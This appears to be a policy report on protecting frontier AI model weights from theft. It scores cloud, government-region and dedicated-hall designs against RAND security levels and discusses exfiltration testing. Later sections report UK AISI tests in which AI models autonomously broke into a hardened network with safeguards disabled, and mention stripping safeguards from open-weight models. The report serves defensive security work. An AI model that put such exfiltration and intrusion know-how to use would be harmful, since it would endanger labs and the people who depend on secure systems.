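SL5 Network        offices, experiments run by AI models, weaker models
   |
   |   hardware cap on everything that leaves the enclave
   |
Weight Enclave     training, inference, fine-tuning, interpretability;
                   runs only tested and signed code
```

Each Weight Enclave sits in a single building, and no network connects one enclave directly to another. If a transfer would exceed the cap, staff must carry the data on encrypted media. This could rule out training one model across several sites. The draft suggests a speculative alternative in which sites exchange training updates once a day on physical media.

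Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the cap to each lab, on the assumption that the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. To stay under the cap, they suggest that the enclave could strip out the model's reasoning and release only the answer, or release a plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside carry it out.

The draft is stricter than RAND about interactive coding, which it bans inside the enclave but RAND allows on an isolated network. An interpretability researcher would therefore have to submit every script for testing and signing. The draft is looser about outside connections. An office in San Francisco can join the wider SL5 Network over a long-distance link, with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, and send requests to the enclave. RAND would allow outside connections to its isolated network only for essential production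 work. Thiergart and colleagues list whether such links are safe against a state as an open question.

The buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and shielding against radio emissions. Two people with the highest of five clearance levels must be present at all times. The government accredits its own secure rooms, but the lab's chief security officer would accredit these buildings, and the draft leaves open whether such self-certification would provide much assurance. According to the draft, a private company may also be unable to vet its staff well enough without government help.

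The chip requirements may take the longest to meet. The draft calls for each AI accelerator to block the host computer from its memory by itself, encrypt its links to other chips and resist tampering. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on a protected area in the main processor. Today's products also don't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. A lab can't add these features to finished chips, so it has to influence manufacturers during the design stage.

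An assessor can't yet use the draft to pass or fail a site, because it gives no figure for the cap and many ordinary controls are still to be added. The draft is more useful to a lab deciding what to order now, because a lab that signs a ten-year lease on a glass-fronted data center in 2027 has probably ruled out SL5 for that building.

### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a facility that would meet SL5 and that RAND believes could be built today with proven technology. This is a smaller departure from the 2024 verdict than it appears, because the facility would only run models that are already trained, which is much less than a frontier lab's ordinary data center does.

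The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with one-way links called data diodes. If requests enter through one diode and answers leave through another, an attacker who breaks into the system that receives the answers can't send commands back through the second diode. Where the parts have to exchange messages, engineers prove mathematically that the rules for the exchange are sound. The facility includes only the features it needs, which leaves less to prove and less for an attacker to exploit.

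In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide deck from March, Comer and Young (2026) describe an AI data center they designed to withstand attack by a state. They started from the losses it must prevent and removed every step it could do without. The resulting site works intermittently, tolerates delay, runs fixed software, has no networking, accepts few physical inputs and keeps almost nobody on the premises. They compare it to a factory. They also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". They give no measurements to support this, but if they are right, it counts against trying to reach SL5 by hardening a commercial cloud, which is general-purpose by design.

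RAND recommends its facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for most other work. A lab couldn't use one to run a consumer chatbot or train its next model. RAND also urges interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that such a facility "can be built" is an engineering judgment made before that work is done. Until someone completes one and skilled attackers test it, the claim that it meets SL5 is based on its design.

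Researchers behind RAND's original levels set out a similar sequence in an essay from IFP, a US think tank. They write that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. They want the US government to fund small pilot sites for running models, and then full-scale SL5 data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

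### What existing certificates leave out

A provider that offers a custom service will point to its certificates, and RAND's own benchmarks refer to some of the same standards, such as NIST SP 800-171 and FedRAMP High. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined how well such standards fit a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It covered NIST's main catalogs, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 audits and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. The think tank found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that nobody designed them for AI training. It identified six gaps:

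- **Traffic.** The standards concentrate on data entering and leaving a site. In a training cluster, most data moves between chips, on networks with no natural point for inspection.
- **Management systems.** The small computers that control each server, and the software that directs them, can spread one break-in across a whole cluster.
- **Hardware and suppliers.** Accelerators, network cards and switches all run software of their own, and there are so few manufacturers that buyers have little power to demand changes.
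- **Checkpoints.** The standards don't say enough about guarding these portable copies of the model.
- **Detection.** Monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
- **Emissions.** Few standards outside classified work ask for enough protection against eavesdropping on equipment.

The second gap matters most for a lab that leaves the cloud. The provider secures the management systems on a rented server, but a lab running its own site has to secure them itself. The foundation recommends treating them as the most sensitive network in the building. A certificate for the rest of the site is little evidence that the lab has done so.

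Like the SL5 Task Force, the foundation would build on SP 800-53 instead of starting again, and NIST is taking the same approach. NIST now calls its project to write AI overlays for that catalog Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July as a first official draft, deals only with the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. Those are the areas in which SL4 differs most from standard cloud, so the draft won't help much in judging a custom service. NIST's agenda for a workshop that month (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the SL5 overlay and on RAND's work on an SL3 standard, but none of this has yet produced an official test for SL4 or SL5.

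### Candidates for the custom service

Three kinds of site could plausibly provide what RAND had in mind: a region a cloud provider runs for secret government data, a dedicated hall inside a provider's data center, and a site the lab owns.

| SL4 requirement | Provider-run secret region | Dedicated hall | Lab-owned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate room | Only if the provider adds one for the lab | Yes | Yes |
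| No third parties at the machines | No, the provider's cleared staff run them | Yes, if the lab's staff do all the work inside | Yes, except when manufacturers send technicians |
| Hardware cap and simple gateways | Only as custom work by the provider | Yes, if the hall has its own control plane | Yes, if the lab builds them |
| Service to the public | No | Yes, within the cap | Yes, within the cap |

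Secret regions have the strongest case for meeting the personnel and physical security requirements. The *SL5 Control Catalog* uses Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle Secret data, as its starting point for SL5. Staff in these regions hold government clearances, which a private lab can't grant. But Impact Level 6 alone doesn't meet SL5, and several agencies may share a region's machines and control plane. These regions exist for government work, so a lab could place a copy of its model there for official users but couldn't move its public service or research there. The lab's security level would still depend on the copies it keeps elsewhere.

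A dedicated hall fits RAND's phrase best. The provider supplies the building, electricity, cooling and outer guards, and the lab controls everything behind the inner door. The contract has to prevent the provider's regional control plane from managing the servers, since that would expose the lab to forged logins and require a fast, general-purpose connection into the hall. The provider would have to install separate management software inside the hall or let the lab manage the servers itself. The contract also has to keep the provider's technicians out, so the lab must employ people who can repair the machines and must destroy failed disks instead of returning them. Under these conditions, the lab is mostly renting a secure building and gives up much of what it pays a cloud company for.

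A lab that builds its own data center no longer has to trust a cloud provider, but it still depends on component suppliers and must manage that risk itself. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the US policy institute IAPS, calls on the Commerce Department to map where data center components come from and to discourage buying them from China. The lab also loses the provider's experienced defenders. RAND expects a security team of about 100 people at SL4, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level hacking. A lab that can't hire these people may be safer using a provider's data center.

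SL4 also calls for auditors to examine the source code of all hardware in use and confirm that it is secure. In 2024, RAND singled out GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. No cloud, secret region or private site meets this requirement by itself, because all three rely on the same few hardware manufacturers. A lab that has built the room, installed the gateway and trained the guards will still need a chipmaker's permission to see the code that runs inside the chips holding its weights.

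## Scoring three complete designs and testing the result

One weakly protected copy of the weights lowers the level of the whole lab, so an assessor has to score complete designs. Take a lab with a 1 TB model that it trains, studies and sells to the public. It is choosing among three designs, each of which would hold every copy of the weights:

- **Design A, standard cloud.** The weights and the keys have separate accounts in the lab's ordinary AWS organization. The lab's master key sits in AWS's shared key service, and the lab rents ordinary virtual servers.
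- **Design B, government region.** All accounts that handle weights belong to a separate organization in GovCloud, with its own management account and staff logins. The lab rents whole GPU servers, keeps the weights on their local disks and holds its keys in a single-customer HSM, which the servers call directly.
- **Design C, dedicated hall.** The provider supplies the building, power and cooling. The lab's own guards staff two checkpoints in front of the machines, and only its employees work inside. The hall runs 20 copies of the model under the lab's own management software. Each copy sits behind a hardware gateway that releases at most 5 percent of the weights a year.

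The lab's rules for its staff are the same in all three designs, so any difference in the score comes from the hosting. Staff log in with hardware security keys, work with the weights through interfaces that make copying them difficult, and need two approvals for sensitive changes.

### The scorecard

In this table, "Lab" means the lab can meet the clause itself, "Provider" means the provider meets it for the lab, and "Open" means the answer depends on how an assessor reads the clause. Independent layers and the hardware audit fall outside RAND's weight-security category, but they affect the result too much to leave out.

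| Level | Clause | A: standard cloud | B: government region | C: dedicated hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Guarded data center | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| SL2 | Weights only on access-controlled servers | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| SL2 | 256-bit encryption, with authentication to use the key | Open | Lab | Lab |
| SL2 | Hardware security keys and logs that nobody can edit | Lab | Lab | Lab |
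| SL3 | A few centrally managed copies | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| SL3 | Cloud network dedicated to sensitive data | Unmet | Provider | Lab |
| SL3 | Unshared machines for weights and keys | Unmet | Lab | Lab |
| SL3 | Copy-resistant interfaces, limits on headcount, two approvals | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| SL3 | No third-party service with access to the weights | Open | Open | Lab |
| SL3 | Guards who don't work for the building's owner; regular sweeps | Open | Open | Lab |
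| SL3 | Two independent layers | Unmet | Open | Lab |
| SL4 | Delay before code changes take effect | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| SL4 | Separate room that third parties may not enter | Unmet | Unmet | Lab |
| SL4 | Output cap and gateways in hardware | Unmet | Unmet | Lab |
| SL4 | Logs protected by hardware | Unmet | Unmet | Lab |
| SL4 | Confidential computing that resists physical attack | Unmet | Unmet | Open |
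| SL4 | Source-code audit of all hardware | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| SL4 | Four independent layers | Unmet | Unmet | Open |
| SL5 | Isolated network, or a sealed device that holds the weights | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| SL5 | Eight independent layers | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |

A strict assessor and a lenient one would place each design one level apart:

| Design | Strict reading | Highest plausible claim | What blocks the next level |
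|---|---|---|---|
| A | SL1 | SL2 | Weights and keys share machines with other customers |
| B | SL2 | SL3 | The lab's machines have no room of their own |
| C | SL3 | SL4, as a claim of equivalent protection | No isolated network or sealed device for the weights |

With Design A, the lab could stop sharing machines at modest cost by renting whole servers and a single-customer HSM. It would still have to satisfy the network clause. To argue for equivalent protection, it would need a separate organization and separate logins, and together, these changes would amount to building most of Design B.

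The lab's SL3 claim for Design B depends on whether the assessor accepts AWS's own guards. The lab should limit the claim to attackers outside AWS's management.

Design C misses SL4 on a strict reading because the lab can't audit the code inside its GPUs. The lab can argue that the hardware cap makes up for much of this gap, since even a GPU with a hidden backdoor could send data out only through the gateway, at no more than 50 GB a year. That argument doesn't cover the gateways, so the lab would have to audit them completely, which is easier because they do so little.

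The cap also makes it hard to persuade labs to adopt Design C, because the hall's 20 gateways can serve only about 200 readers at a time. A lab with millions of customers would be tempted to train in the hall and serve the public from Design A, and its security level would then be Design A's.

### Counting independent layers

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Reviewers must test each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the system's security. It asks for several layers because an attacker may know of flaws that nobody else does, and a flaw that defeats one layer should still leave another in place.

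Design A appears to have two layers, since a thief needs both the file and the key, and these are in different accounts. Whether both accounts hold depends on what the thief controls:

| What the thief controls | Weight-storage account | Key account |
|---|---|---|
| A storage administrator's login | Falls | Holds |
| The management account | Falls | Falls |
| The company's login service | Falls | Falls |
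| A forged login that the provider accepts | Falls | Falls |

The separation is worth having because it protects against the storage administrator, who is a realistic threat. But any one of three failures defeats both accounts, so an assessor should count them as one layer.

A shared dependency can make two controls much more likely to fail together. Suppose each control has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 percent. If half of each control's failures come from a login system they share, that chance is about 0.5 percent, or 50 times as high. Adding a third account under the same login system would barely change that figure.

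In Design B, the HSM has its own logins, so an intruder with a forged GovCloud administrator identity can copy the encrypted files but can't use the key. The stored weights therefore have two layers of protection. The running model has only one at first, because the same identity lets the intruder enter the inference servers and remove the gateway that limits the servers' output.

The lab can add a second layer by closing those servers to all logins and releasing the key only to a server that proves it is running approved software. A program with its own logins would have to check that proof. The intruder could then start a new server but couldn't get the key for it. Someone who hacked a running server would still have to get past the gateway. Both layers depend on the software AWS runs beneath the servers, so they count as two against outsiders and the lab's own staff but not against AWS.

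Design C has more defenses, but they protect against different attacks. Guards don't stop someone who breaks in over the network, and a slow cable doesn't stop someone who carries out a disk. The lab therefore has to count the defenses on each route separately and report the lowest number.

A thief attacking over the network has to get past a gateway that accepts only simple requests, servers that run only signed code, and a cable with limited bandwidth. The cable counts as a layer only if the lab notices the theft in time, because 20 copies running at full output could send out a 100 GB compressed model in five weeks. A second gateway from a different manufacturer could bring the total to four layers.

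The physical route has fewer layers, two or, on a generous count, three, when SL4 requires four. Two checkpoints staffed by the same guards count as one layer, like two accounts under one management account, because a corrupt guard commander can open both. The provider's outer guards work for someone else, so they can count as a second layer. The chips' own protection would be the third, but researchers defeated the current versions in 2025.

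RAND doesn't list the eight layers it has in mind for SL5. None of the three designs comes close to that number on any route.

### Tests that would support a claim

A scorecard records what a lab has built, and only an attack shows whether it works. RAND's testing requirements become stricter with each level:

| Level | Main tests |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The lab's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
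| SL2 | An accredited outside firm reviews and attacks the system before the lab treats it as secure; the lab pays outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | The lab's own testers attack continuously, including the building; an elite outside team attacks with inside knowledge |
| SL4 | The outside team has experience against foreign intelligence services; software and people try to get data out from the inside |
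| SL5 | A dedicated team searches for unknown flaws in everything the system relies on |

The SL3 exercise is a white-box test, meaning the attacking team can read the system's design and code. RAND wants the team to have substantial funding and a record of finding and exploiting flaws. The lab gives the team staff credentials, so it can act as a disgruntled employee, and any other access it requests to test a different part of the system. The team pays special attention to the interface to the weights and the logins that protect it.

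On a cloud, the lab should hand over several identities in turn, because each tests a different boundary:

1. A researcher who may use the model but not copy it.
2. An AI agent's role.
3. An administrator of the weight-storage account.
4. An administrator of the key account.
5. An administrator of the management account.

The fifth identity also simulates a forged login. The lab can't create a new flaw in AWS's control plane, but it can give the team the powers that such a flaw would provide. In Design A, the team could quickly enter both accounts through the default administrator role. In Design B, it should reach only encrypted files and servers it can't log in to.

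Providers don't let customers attack their shared systems or break into their buildings at will. The tests of Designs A and B therefore leave out the parts that the provider runs, and for those parts the lab has to rely on reviews that the provider commissions. In Design C, the lab can test the inner checkpoints and the gateways itself.

A single clean test result is weak evidence of security. If a good team finds a serious hole half the time when there is one, three such teams working separately would all miss it one time in eight. An assessor learns much more from a report that lists what the team tried, how long it had and how far it got than from a pass. RAND also wants frequent comparisons between the software in use and a protected master copy, which can catch changes made after the testers leave.

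At SL4, the lab assumes during testing that the attacker is already inside. It places software next to the weights, where the software continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. Some people call this blue-dye testing, after the dye that plumbers use to trace leaks. Separately, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out, and the lab closes each one the team finds.

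The lab can run both tests on a decoy file of random numbers as large as the model, so that getting the file out does no harm. For Design C, the lab can also calculate the result in advance. A gateway capped at 1,585 bytes a second should release no more than 5.7 MB in an hour, however much data the software tries to send. If more arrives outside, either the cap is faulty or data is leaving by another route.

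A lab on Design A or B should also run these tests, because they would reveal forgotten routes such as shared disk snapshots. Passing them wouldn't raise the lab to SL4, since an intruder with enough rights could change the software limits afterward.

### A hardened network for $168

All these scores assume attackers as RAND described them in 2024. New evidence about what a small budget can buy comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes AI models attacking a simulated company network without human help. The institute is part of the UK government. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

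| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. RAND assumes an amateur attacker has several days and up to $1,000, enough for five runs at the median cost.

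The institute spent five months building and securing the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

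Other conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute explained earlier in the year that its test networks generally start with the attacker already inside.

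The missing defenders matter most for a lab at SL2 or above, which must have qualified people on call at all hours. They would have time to notice an attack that took 15 hours, the median. The success rate is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 12 runs would have succeeded without the head start. The institute did not test a theft of model weights or an attack on a cloud provider's control plane.

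Another evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), includes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category, which suggests a limit to their abilities. These results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

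Progress has been quick enough that any limit may be temporary. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's easier network. The institute reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute measures the trend by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months.

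### Whether the 2024 attacker classes still hold

RAND defined its attackers by their resources, and those definitions still make sense. But attackers' capabilities with those resources have changed, and RAND warned that its feasibility scores described conditions at the time of writing and might shift substantially.

It also warned against judging security by what an attack costs to develop. An estimate might put the price of a new way into the Chrome browser at $500,000, for example, but a state that has already built its tools pays far less for each extra use. AI gives everyone else the same advantage, because the model's developer has already paid for the expertise and attackers pay only for the hours they use.

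Under RAND's method, a change in one score can move a protective measure to a lower level. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for finding unknown flaws, which is too low to require a defense. If an AI model raises that score to 2, defenses against unknown flaws belong at SL1. The argument for two independent layers, which exist partly to withstand such flaws, would then apply at SL2 or even SL1.

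The deadlines for software updates look dated too. SL2 allows labs 21 days to install security updates on production systems, and SL3 allows seven days for critical ones. Almost 11 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would fit back to back in seven days. If models can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, a lab that takes the full seven days is exposed for nearly all of that time.

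A larger budget now buys many more attempts. With $1 million, a syndicate could pay for about 5,950 median runs. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance against a well-defended lab, the probability of at least one success would be 99.7 percent. The real probability would be lower, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way and thousands of attempts would set off alarms. But the size of RAND's syndicate, ten skilled people, no longer limits how many attacks it can run at once.

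Amateurs don't yet have the tool that the AI Security Institute tested. They would have to get past the public version's safeguards or wait for a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. In its 2025 evaluations, the institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months in cyber skills, and the gap later narrowed. If the delay were again six to ten months, a free equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between May and September 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps.

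Some attacks haven't become cheaper in the same way. A model can't walk past a guard or attach equipment to a server, and an amateur with $1,000 still can't offer an engineer much of a bribe. RAND's top class of attackers also has access that states built over decades, which a subscription to a model doesn't provide.

The level definitions therefore stay valid longer than the lists of measures for each level. SL2 still means a system that can likely stop most opportunistic professionals, but a lab that meets the 2024 list may no longer have such a system. The gap between list and definition is widest for Design A, which relies on software checks and correct settings. By contrast, the slow cable in Design C carries the same number of bytes whether a person or a model is attacking. An assessor should date each claim and say whether the assumed attacker has an AI model without safeguards.

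Labs can use the same models for defense. At $168 a run, 100 attempts against a test copy of a lab's network would cost $16,800, so the lab could repeat the exercise after every major change. An elite human team would still have to look for weaknesses the model misses.

### What labs have estimated and promised

No major lab has published a full scorecard against RAND's clauses. The best-known outside estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, in her May 2025 talk *Security*. She thought most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She also thought a few very advanced labs might have started on parts of SL4, while some seemed to be much lower.

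Thiergart presented this as her own estimate and said nobody had stated it publicly. She is unusually well placed to judge because her group includes about 40 people from across the industry. But the group's mission is to make SL5 possible, so she has a reason to stress how far labs have to go. The estimate is a year and a half old. It would place most labs between Designs A and B.

Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry, which is weaker than a promise to reach it alone. A lab that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't may fall behind them, so there is a case for moving together. But in *Security*, Thiergart says that SL5 needs coordination between industry and government, unlike SL4 and below. If she is right, a lab could build something like Design C without waiting for anyone, and the obstacles are the expense and the loss of speed. She suggests that governments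 offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a given level.

Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. These are also recommendations for the field as a whole. Under this scheme, hacking ability alone would place a model only at SL2, the highest level Design A can plausibly meet.

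OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by what they can do. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI doesn't specify in this definition which attackers it must keep away from the model's weights, so the definition can't be converted into a RAND level. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it had increased its testing of safeguards and security controls to suit these capabilities.

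According to Constantin, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its launch in November 2026, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The institute tested the model with its safeguards off, and a thief who took the weights could also run it without them.
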